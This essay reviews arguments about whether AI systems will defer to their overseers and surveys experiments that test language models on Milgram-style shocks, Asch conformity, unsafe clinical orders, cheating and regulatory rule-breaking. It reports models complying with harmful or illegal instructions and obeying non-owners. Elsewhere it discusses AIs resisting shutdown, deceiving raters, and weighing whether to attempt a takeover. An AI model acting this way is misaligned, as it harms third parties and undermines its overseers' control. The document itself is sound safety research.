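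Yudkowsky and Soares apply the reasoning behind the titanium example to humans as well as machines. Hardly anyone would take a pill that made them want to commit murder, even if they would enjoy the murders afterwards. Byrnes accepts that people welcome only changes to themselves that look good by their present standards, such as growing wiser, and object to brainwashing. William Patrick let Nixon end his weapons programme, but that doesn't suggest he would have let Nixon rewrite his opinions. So human deference has never included much of what researchers mean by corrigibility. An AI with a perfect copy of Approval Reward might take orders as willingly as a good employee and still object to being switched off.

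### Three kinds of AI system

Byrnes answers step 4 differently for each of three kinds of AI. Language models learn largely by imitating people, so they show some approval-like behaviour. He takes no side on whether that behaviour would survive as the models grew more powerful. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says imitation makes it easy for developers to get helpful and honest behaviour from them.

His 2026 essay gives another reason for pessimism, which also applies to language models. He argues that an AI can accomplish impressive things in only two ways. It can imitate skilled humans and pick up their restraint along with their skills, or it can want certain results and search for actions that bring them about. He calls the second way consequentialism and expects it to be ruthless by default. If language models remain imitators, he thinks they will fall short of superintelligence and some other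 design will reach it. If developers push them far beyond what humans know, he thinks they can do so only by making the models consequentialist. He expected the first outcome, but readers who think he underrates language models still have to answer his argument about the second.

Byrnes, Yann LeCun and the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Rich Sutton expect reinforcement-learning agents to lead to human-level general AI. Byrnes is definite that these agents will have no Approval Reward unless programmers write it into the reward function. Even an accurate copy of the human drive might work differently in a machine that did not grow up with a human body, at human speed, in a human society. Byrnes's reasoning about the robot also counts against LeCun's idea of making people's praise rewarding, because an agent can win praise by deceiving people.

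Byrnes thinks that, under the usual assumptions, Approval Reward cannot fit into ideal utility maximisers, which are mathematical models of perfectly consistent agents. As in the titanium example, such an agent's attitudes to its own desires all follow from its goal, so it has no separate source of shame or pride. This explains why theorists who start from such models find human deference puzzling. The argument applies less to real machines, since a system can be very capable without being a perfect maximiser.

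### People who lack the drive or redirect it

The first two steps rest on thin evidence. Byrnes describes the cell groups as hypothetical and says researchers have not worked out all the details of how the drive operates. He infers the drive from everyday behaviour, which might have other causes. Children could learn to value approval because approving adults feed and protect them, just as they learn to value money. If so, an AI that depended on people might learn to value approval without any special drive. Byrnes could reply that such an AI would seek approval only when it was useful, whereas people feel ashamed even of things nobody could discover. This reply works if learned values fade when they stop being useful, but people keep many habits that are no longer useful.

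Some people seem to lack the drive. Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people are motivated from within to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are sociopaths or similar. Such people can do very well in organisations. Byrnes describes a former boss, who now heads research at a major American university, as a high-functioning sociopath. Pay and ambition can evidently produce much compliance without the wish for approval. This weakens step 2 and might seem to offer hope for machines that lack that wish.

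Byrnes answers that institutions survive such people because almost everyone else takes pride in the rules and will go to some trouble to expose and punish anyone who breaks them. He expects that no powerful future AI will have this motivation. An institution can manage a few ruthless employees among many conscientious ones, but if AI systems did most of the work, including checking on one another, there would be no conscientious majority to catch the cheats.

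People who have the drive can redirect it. A reader of Byrnes's article commented that they had deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character, and had begun to feel proud of acting selfishly. Byrnes told another reader that he had "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in a powerful AI, though he could not prove that it wouldn't. Besides pride, the drive produces a desire to impress real people in the future. An AI with that desire would have a reason to protect it from change, and could satisfy it by manipulating those people. Whether an AI has the drive therefore does not determine whether it will defer or rebel.

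### Human text and human ratings

Human-like motives could come from sources other than evolution. In a 2025 essay criticising Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which uses natural selection as a model for AI training, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out a difference between the two. Selection could not have made humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. Pretraining, by contrast, gives a language model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers begin to shape its behaviour, so they can direct it towards something it already represents.

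Carlsmith accepts that an AI could understand honesty without caring about it, as a good con man does, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape the AI's motivations. He also finds it significant that fairly simple fine-tuning has produced behaviour that holds up reasonably well in situations the training did not cover. In his view, pessimists who count every episode of strange AI behaviour as evidence for their position should also count the many uneventful conversations as evidence against it.

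Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another explanation for the good behaviour, which is that a system trained to predict human text may be playing the part of a corrigible assistant for reasons that would not make it truly corrigible. Experiments can test how models respond when authority conflicts with their other aims, but the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book illustrates a limit of such tests with a colleague named Bob. Making Bob the pretend dictator of a small town, where the townspeople can still remove him, would not show how he would behave with an army at his command.

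Developers often fine-tune a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. By Byrnes's reasoning, this has the same problem as the robot's button as a substitute for the evolved drive, because raters can score only what they see. One reader of his article mentions a robot arm that learned from human feedback to fool the people judging it. The raters' reward also lacks access to thoughts, which he thinks is what makes human approval special. In principle, developers could supply that access by scoring an AI's plans as well as its answers, if they had reliable ways to read the plans.

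Still, unlike a blank robot, a language model starts fine-tuning having already learned from many descriptions of people who tell the truth when lying would benefit them. Training it to give honest-looking answers might strengthen that pattern instead of creating a new habit of looking honest. Byrnes's four cases show which lesson the rewards favour in the long run, but not which one a model learns first when it starts with detailed knowledge of human character.

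Byrnes expects the influence of human text to fade in any case. In a comment on his 2026 essay, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and opening it to find that they have made as much scientific progress as human civilisation. For that, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks they would have to judge ideas by their results, so that century by century, consequentialism would replace what they had learned from people.

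A reader objected that humans made all that progress while keeping their social instincts, so models that imitated human learning closely enough might do so too. Byrnes replied that language models imitate what people know far better than how people learn. A model can write like someone who has just spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, but he doubts that it can copy how that person improved. He was judging the models of early 2026, and his reply would be weaker if later models learned more like people do.

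### The same behaviour from a different source

Even if AI's deference comes from a different source, that may not matter. Dogs follow people readily because of breeding and children do so partly because of upbringing, but an observer who saw only the obedience might not care about the difference. Carlsmith thinks people should compare humans and AI systems by their overall pattern of behaviour. He says it is not enough to show that an AI's conduct emerges from messy internal processes, because human conduct does too.

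The source of an AI's behaviour still matters for predicting what it will do in a new situation. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an unfamiliar concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training and testing. The two AIs will behave differently in some situations, and people will find it harder to foresee which ones because they don't share the second concept. The difference need not be disastrous, since two honest people can disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying and their friends still trust them both.

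This answers part of the argument against LeCun, because an AI can defer reliably without an evolved drive to do so. But LeCun offered the good behaviour of clever human staff as a reason for confidence, and people have thousands of years of experience of how human subordinates behave, including when they could seize power. If an AI's deference comes from another source, we need separate experience of how AIs behave.

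### How human-like safe motives must be

Carlsmith uses "human-like motives" to mean motives built from concepts that people would recognise. An AI obsessed with making paperclips would count if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. This differs from Byrnes's sense of human-likeness, which concerns the drives themselves. Carlsmith thinks an AI can be safe without human drives or a perfect grasp of human concepts, as long as it follows instructions and refuses to seize power.

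He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI which reshaped the whole future to suit its values would need exactly the right values, because extreme optimisation magnifies small errors. But he does not want anyone to build such an AI. Refusing certain acts seems to him a more forgiving task, closer to recognising photographs of cats than to producing the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make on pictures doctored to fool them, but they often work well on ordinary pictures unlike those in their training.

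His account of when an AI would go rogue has four parts: how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failing, how content it is with its best legitimate option, and how averse it is to the act itself. The earlier sum about coups can illustrate the last of these. An officer who would gain 4 from a successful coup and lose 12 from a failed one needed a chance of success above 0.75, and an AI with the same stakes in a takeover would too. Now give the AI an aversion to the act worth 3, which it pays whether or not it succeeds. If p is its chance of success, the attempt pays only when

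4p − 12(1 − p) > 3,

which means p must be above about 0.94. With an aversion of 5, it would not try even if it were certain to win.

Once an AI is strong enough to be sure of success, fear of failure no longer restrains it, but aversion to the act still does. In the case of his robot, Byrnes thinks ordinary training raises the 12, the cost of getting caught, and adds nothing to the aversion. Carlsmith thinks training might be able to create the aversion without copying the human approval drive, and their conclusions differ mainly on this point.

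He wants the aversion to apply to actions directly, like a personal rule against lying. Someone with such a rule won't lie now, even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. Likewise, the AI should follow its instructions now, even if it will then be shut down and follow none tomorrow. It would not be trying to maximise how much it follows instructions overall, so it would not have that reason to resist the button.

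Theorists in Yudkowsky's tradition reply that an agent whose choices don't fit one consistent utility function can be led into a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and that a very capable agent would avoid this. Carlsmith doubts that these losses are large enough to matter much. He notes that people who want to succeed usually gain more from energy and charm than from making their preferences perfectly consistent. He also thinks an agent could have consistent preferences at each moment while its utility function changed from one moment to the next.

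He takes two practical difficulties more seriously. An AI that pursues a long-term aim may find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. An aversion to lying, for example, would not stop a takeover that involved no lies. The rules also need the right weight. If they are too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh them, but if they are absolute, the AI may be too cautious to be of much use. Both difficulties would affect an AI with thoroughly human concepts too. He also worries, less specifically, that advanced minds may have a strong tendency to want to act for themselves, so designers who want a willing servant would always be working against that tendency.

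Carlsmith is much less confident about superintelligence than about the systems that come before it. He hopes that AIs of intermediate ability, about as reliable as the chatbots of 2025 and with limited opportunities to do harm, could help researchers find better ways to control what later systems want. He thinks that relying on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to turn down power could work, but it seems to him "extremely dangerous". A cat classifier can make occasional mistakes and still be a success, but an AI able to take over the world would have to refuse every chance to do so.

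## How language models respond to authority and group pressure

Byrnes and Carlsmith disagree about whether language models' human-like behaviour will last as models grow more powerful. The answer depends partly on the kind of behaviour. Researchers have run versions of Milgram's and Asch's experiments on language models and asked models to break rules in simulated hospitals and offices. The models often comply. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, the computer scientist Anvesh Rao Vijjini says that models "are simply copying" what happens in human conversations, which could mean at least three things.

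### What "merely imitating" could mean

A model that appears to defer to authority may be recalling a known result. Textbooks and websites describe Milgram's experiment so often that a model could recognise the set-up and supply the well-known ending. The model may also be playing a role set by the prompt. If cast as a junior nurse, for example, it may write what a junior nurse would probably say. It may also have learned from text a settled tendency to go along with people in charge. That tendency would show up in ordinary work, where the model has no role to play and no famous experiment to recognise.

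Researchers can tell these apart by changing one feature of an experiment and seeing whether the obedience or conformity survives.

| Change to the experiment | Recalling a result | Playing a role | Settled tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop naming or signalling the experiment | Effect shrinks or disappears | Little change | Little change |
| Replace familiar content with invented content | Effect shrinks or disappears | Little change | Little change |
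| Remove or reverse the role in the prompt | Little change | Effect disappears or reverses | Effect mostly remains |

A model may be recalling a result, playing a role, showing a settled tendency, or doing more than one of these at once. The difference matters for premise 4, the claim that what AI copies from human text is no substitute for evolved dispositions. If a model is only recalling a result, the experiment is no evidence of how it would behave in a job. If it is playing a role, whoever writes the prompt decides how deferential it is. A settled tendency is closest to what a human employee has, although further training could change it.

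### An Asch experiment with and without its name

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) is the most careful attempt to separate these explanations. It adapts several classic psychology experiments for language models. In the Asch task, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model gave its own.

Bose told some models that they were taking part in a replication of the Asch conformity experiment and described the same task to others as routine group work. The task used either Asch's lines or an invented equivalent, matching strings of symbols, which was unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. The prompt also gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Bose tested two sizes of Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all of which are open-weight (anyone can download them). The table shows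 how often each model followed the wrong majority, as a percentage of about 120 answers.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named, lines | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not named, invented symbols | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Named, lines | 0 | 0.4 | 83.3 |
| Named, invented symbols | 0.8 | 0 | 39.2 |
| Named, agreeable personality, lines | 10.0 | 46.2 | 96.7 |
| Named, agreeable personality, invented symbols | 2.2 | 3.8 | 85.8 |

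None of the models conformed to any meaningful extent when the prompt did not name the experiment, whereas Asch's participants gave the majority's answer on more than a third of comparable trials. The models therefore showed no consistent tendency to follow a group on this task.

Llama 3.3 70B's conformity seems to come from recall. With the agreeable personality, it conformed on 46.2% of the line trials but only 3.8% of the trials with invented symbols. The role was the same in both, so if role-playing had been enough, the model should also have conformed often with the invented symbols.

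The result for gpt-oss-120B is harder to classify. Without a personality, its conformity roughly halved when the content changed, which suggests some recall. With the agreeable personality, its conformity barely fell. The model seems to have learned a general idea of what participants in a conformity experiment do, and to act it out on new material when prompted to be agreeable. In some replies, it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. This would be clear evidence of conformity against one's own judgement in a person, but it is weaker evidence in a model, because a model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer.

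The model's conformity rate of 83.3% was more than twice the human rate, so it was also not copying Asch's figure. The difference may arise because repeated runs sample one model, not different people. If a model has learned that participants conform, it may conform nearly every time, even though only some humans do.

The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" also contains the word "conformity", which could act as an instruction. Bose suggests checking this by giving the task a false name, such as a study of anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on people's estimates. If the model then stopped conforming and started anchoring, it would be following the label instead of recognising the experiment. Bose has not yet run this test.

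Tests of other effects on gpt-oss-120B show that a model can copy one human bias and not another. People tend to choose a safe option when a choice is about gains and a gamble when it is about losses. The model showed little of this tendency until the prompt named the effect, and then showed it more strongly in invented scenarios than in the textbook one. This is evidence against simple recall, though Bose used only one scenario of each kind. For anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, naming the effect made little difference. The model ignored the number when it knew the fact in question, and gave almost exactly that number when the quantity was invented. This may have been sensible, since the model had no other clue to the invented quantity's size.

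The personality sentence had the largest effect. The disagreeable version eliminated conformity in all three models. In a test of whether a small favour makes someone more willing to grant a demanding request, gpt-oss-120B always agreed when given the agreeable personality and almost never when given the disagreeable one, whether or not it had received the favour. The sentences described people who value harmony or are comfortable disagreeing, so they came close to telling the model what to do. Still, nobody could change a human employee's willingness to comply so completely with one sentence.

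Other researchers have found that models do conform without being invited to. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes models that did well on a simple visual test when tested alone but gave wrong answers under pressure from a majority. Differences between the tasks may explain why these results disagree with Bose's. Bose's text-only models could read the lengths of the lines as numbers, which left almost no uncertainty. A model judging a picture has more reason to treat other answers as evidence, just as people conform more when a task is hard. Bose also mentions an earlier benchmark, BenchForm, in which models often followed their peers on reasoning problems, and more often when the majority was larger.

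### Milgram's experiment with a model as the teacher

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai included Milgram's experiment in a 2023 test of whether models could simulate groups of human participants. An OpenAI model that predated ChatGPT reproduced the broad pattern of obedience Milgram found. The study was openly a simulation, so it shows that the model could predict human obedience, not that it was itself obedient.

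More recent experiments give the model the teacher's part. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested 11 open-weight models, using scripted lines for the experimenter and the learner. The model had 12 numbered shock buttons, and the experimenter told it to press the next one after each wrong answer. It had to begin each reply with a set word for pressing or refusing, and could then add comments. When it refused, the experimenter urged it to continue, up to five times in the whole session. If it refused again after the fifth urging, the session ended.

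The researchers also varied three conditions:

- whether the model could see its own earlier comments or only its earlier choices
- whether the experimenter's final demand included a threat to shut the model down
- whether the software answered every second request itself, recording a press as though the model had made it

Pihlakas and Dagohoy ran each model 30 times in each of the eight combinations, or 2,640 runs. They report that most models reached or approached the highest shock, and that the models expressed distress while complying, as Milgram's participants did. The distress is visible in the transcripts, but they have not measured how common it was.

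Most models rarely went as far as the cases described in the paper's summary. The models pressed the top button in 800 of the 2,640 runs (30%). Three fairly small models, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B, Google's Gemma 3n and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, accounted for 615 of those 800 runs. In the condition closest to Milgram's, with comments kept, no threat and no inserted presses, 65 of 330 runs (20%) reached the top button, and the same three models accounted for 63 of them. MiniMax-M2.5 pressed the top button once in 240 runs and Kimi K2.5 never did.

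The software around the models also caused some of the obedience. When a model refused in the wrong format, the program discarded the reply and asked again, and the model sometimes then complied. Between a third and three-fifths of gpt-oss-120B's replies had an invalid format, depending on the condition. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most of these were refusals, though they have not checked.

A team led by Ziv Ben-Zion of the University of Haifa found much more obedience. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, Ben-Zion describes 80 runs with Google's Gemini, two versions of ChatGPT, and Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. In 79% of them, the model went up to 450 volts. The researchers did not tell the models that the experiment was a simulation. However, when a model refused because it was an AI, they told it to imagine that it was human, so some of the 79% came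 from models playing that role after a refusal.

Afterwards, the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood right and wrong and obeyed anyway. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports a similar gap in GPT-5, which condemned morally questionable acts but often helped with them when working as an agent. It refused completely when the user expressed malicious intent. These findings may not show that the models deferred against their own judgement. Ben-Zion's team asked for the moral ratings after the shocks, and a model can give a sound rating when asked even if that judgement played no part in its earlier choice.

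Neither team disguised Milgram's experiment, so neither can rule out that the models were recalling it from training. The differences between models are some evidence that recall isn't the whole explanation. All 11 models in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study faced the same script and had presumably been trained on descriptions of Milgram's results, yet one went to the highest shock level in 96% of runs and another never did. That difference must come from the models themselves, most likely from how their developers trained them.

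### Continuing the pattern of earlier answers

Pihlakas and Dagohoy suggest another explanation that doesn't involve authority. If a language model's last seven replies all began with the word for pressing, the most likely beginning for the eighth is the same word. The model might then continue past a point at which it would have refused if the request had come first. Gilbert thought small steps trapped Milgram's participants in a similar way, but a person who keeps going may be trying to justify what he has done, whereas a model may simply be extending a sequence.

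Two of their results fit this idea. Models reached the top button in 459 runs when the software inserted presses and in 341 when it did not. They reached it in 470 runs when they could see only their earlier choices and in 330 when they could also see their comments. A history without comments is a purer sequence of presses, but it also lacks the model's earlier objections, which may help it refuse later. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people likewise followed a majority less often after writing down their own judgement.

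The inserted presses also halve the number of times the model can refuse. If a model has the same chance of pressing each time, regardless of what came before, and gets through 12 requests in a share S of runs, it should get through six in √S of them. In the condition closest to Milgram's, gpt-oss-20B reached the top in 20 of 30 runs (67%) without inserted presses and 25 of 30 (83%) with them. The square root of 0.67 is 0.82, so the lost chances to refuse could explain the whole increase. Gemma 3n rose from 15 of 30 runs to 27, while the same calculation predicts about 21, so the inserted presses may have had some additional influence on it. The calculation is rough, because it ignores the limit on how often the experimenter can insist, and 30 runs is a small number.

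Bose's results limit how general the explanation can be. In the unnamed Asch task, gpt-oss-120B read five identical wrong answers and then gave the right one every time. If it were merely extending sequences, it would have added a sixth wrong answer. Its own earlier replies may influence it more than other participants' answers do. The same model also showed no sign of the sunk-cost effect, the human tendency to persist with a failing project because one has already invested in it. This is some evidence against another explanation that Pihlakas and Dagohoy consider for people, although in Bose's test the model only read about the earlier investment in the prompt and had not made it.

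Researchers could test pattern continuation more directly. Pihlakas and Dagohoy propose hiding all of the model's past actions, which should reduce obedience if the pattern is responsible. Researchers could also insert earlier refusals. If models continue patterns, they should then refuse more often, even with the same experimenter giving the same orders. A third test could keep the rising sequence of buttons but remove the experimenter, to see how much the model's behavior depends on the experimenter.

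### How much the rank of the speaker matters

If models have learned to defer to authority, they should respond differently to the same request from people of different rank. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested this by making models talk to one another. They gave each model a character from one of 14 unequal pairs, such as a principal and a teacher or a manager and an employee. In some conversations, one character tried to persuade the other of something. In others, one character asked for something a model ought to refuse, ranging from harmful requests to a dirty joke. Another model judged the outcomes and agreed with human raters about 80% of the time.

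All six models showed the expected differences, but they were small. Higher-ranked characters persuaded the other character in 18% to 31% of conversations, depending on the model, and lower-ranked characters did so in 16% to 25%. Models complied with 7.4% to 11.5% of unsafe requests from superiors and 5.2% to 8.1% of those from subordinates. Within each model, the gap in compliance was 2 to 4 percentage points. Larger models tended to show smaller gaps. In the Llama family, the persuasive advantage of higher rank fell from 6.1 points in the 8-billion-parameter model to 1.6 points in the 70-billion-parameter model.

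Since the prompts assigned every rank, the experiment mainly shows how models play the role of a subordinate. The researchers also told some models to suppress the effect of rank. GPT-5 then complied with almost no unsafe requests from anyone, while two small open-weight models changed much less. GPT-5's response to this instruction is more consistent with role-playing than with a fixed tendency.

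Vijjini and colleagues attribute the effects mainly to pretraining, because they found no significant difference between models that had learned from examples of good answers and models that had also learned from human preferences. But both groups had already had some fine-tuning, so the comparison shows only that the extra preference training made little difference. To show that the behaviour came from human text, the researchers would need to test models that had only been through pretraining.

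A much larger experiment also found that rank had a small effect. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models short hospital cases in which someone had asked for something unsafe, such as treating a patient without consent. The models chose between four responses, two of them unsafe. Some versions of the cases added one of six kinds of pressure, including an order from a superior, an assurance that someone else would take responsibility, and a claim that colleagues had already complied. The models gave about 10.1 million answers in total.

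With no added pressure, models already chose an unsafe response 14.3% of the time. An order from a superior raised this by 1.7 percentage points to 16.0%, the highest rate of the seven conditions. A short reminder to check or escalate anything unsafe had a much larger effect, reducing the rate to 8.3% without pressure and 9.6% with an order. In cases based on real hospital discharge notes, models chose unsafe responses far more often, but the pattern was similar. The rate was 44.4% without pressure and 48.6% with an order.

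Options A and B were unsafe, and most of the unsafe answers were A, so a tendency to pick the first option may have inflated the rates in every condition, though it would not explain the difference between conditions. Even so, most of the unsafe compliance occurred without any sign of authority, so the request seems to have mattered more than who made it.

### Obeying more than people do

A system that had only copied human deference should obey about as often as people do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) compares human agents with language models. People gave the agents written instructions, in some cases asking them to cheat for money. Both kinds of agent overwhelmingly complied with requests to be honest. When told to cheat as much as possible, most of the models complied, while the human agents were much more likely to refuse and act honestly,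 although they would have earned more by complying. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *What if using AI could make you more dishonest?*, the models accepted such requests in 80% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and the task, and explicit warnings against cheating did little to change this.

Copying human text does not easily explain why the models deferred more than people did in this experiment. Fine-tuning is a better candidate, because developers reward models for doing what users ask. The human agents presumably also felt some restraint that the models lacked, such as guilt or the fear of looking dishonest.

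Models can also give way to the person they are talking to when a more distant authority forbids what that person wants. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up 12 models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company's messaging system. A state regulation required certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the toner cartridges and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800, so complying cost $2,400 more.

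When the prompt stated the rule as a plain command, ten of the 12 models obeyed it every time. Okamoto and colleagues then told the models that breaking the rule carried a fine of $2,400, but that an audit was unlikely. If "unlikely" means a 10% chance, the expected fine is $240, and breaking the law saves $2,160 on average. Compliance fell from 100% of runs to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Five other models still obeyed every time. The researchers compare this to a study of day-care centres, where a fine for collecting children late led more parents to be late, apparently because they treated it as a price.

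Pressure from managers and ordinary employees also led to many violations, as did news of what had happened to other firms' agents. Compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across the models, and neither standard safety benchmarks nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's rate. The assistants cited the regulation in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so they had rarely forgotten it. Employees could also sometimes persuade a rule-breaking assistant to obey the law.

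This behaviour looks more like a strong tendency to do whatever is asked in the current conversation than like respect for authority. A junior employee who defers to authority would presumably give more weight to a manager than to a colleague, and more to the law than to either. Tyler's work on why people obey the law suggests that many people give the law this weight even when nobody is watching. Some of the models also did so. The variation between models suggests that training can produce either disposition, and that evolution isn't necessary.

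### Whose orders a model follows

A company that relies on obedient AI needs it to obey the right people. Corrigibility is narrower than obedience because it concerns only the people responsible for the system. A model that follows any confident stranger could be easy for its owner to correct, but also easy for someone else to turn against the owner.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a two-week trial of six agents on a live chat server. Researchers gave the agents email accounts, stored files and control of a computer, and told them to help any researcher who asked. Twenty people made requests, some harmless and some meant to find weaknesses. The agents complied with some requests from people who were not their owners, and the testers recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Because the agents had been told to help any researcher who asked, obeying their owners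 also made them vulnerable to outsiders.

None of the shock experiments tests whether a model would accept correction. The shutdown threat in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's study comes closest. Models reached the top button in 406 runs with the threat and 394 without it, so the threat made little difference. This is limited evidence that the models had little tendency to preserve themselves, because the threat was just a line in a script. The threat also differs from correction, because complying with it meant harming a third person, whereas an operator who wants to retrain a model asks only that it not resist.

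The low stakes may also have affected the other results. Bose cites work showing that models can carry out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognise a situation as unreal. Milgram's critics raised the same objection about participants who doubted that the shocks were real. A model has even more reason for doubt, because the experiment appeared in its training data and the learner is a few lines of text. Okamoto and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by placing their models in an ordinary office conversation and still found widespread rule-breaking, but the purchases in that study were also imaginary.

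Most of the models in these experiments were open-weight, and several were small. Even the better-known commercial models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were no longer among the strongest by late 2026. In some comparisons, larger models seemed to resist authority better. They were less affected by rank in Vijjini and colleagues' study, and gpt-oss-120B reached the top shock in 61 of 240 runs, compared with 183 for gpt-oss-20B. If stronger models refuse harmful orders more often, they may be better at judging whom to obey, or they may depend less on anyone's instructions. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to check whether the same models still accept correction from the people responsible for them.
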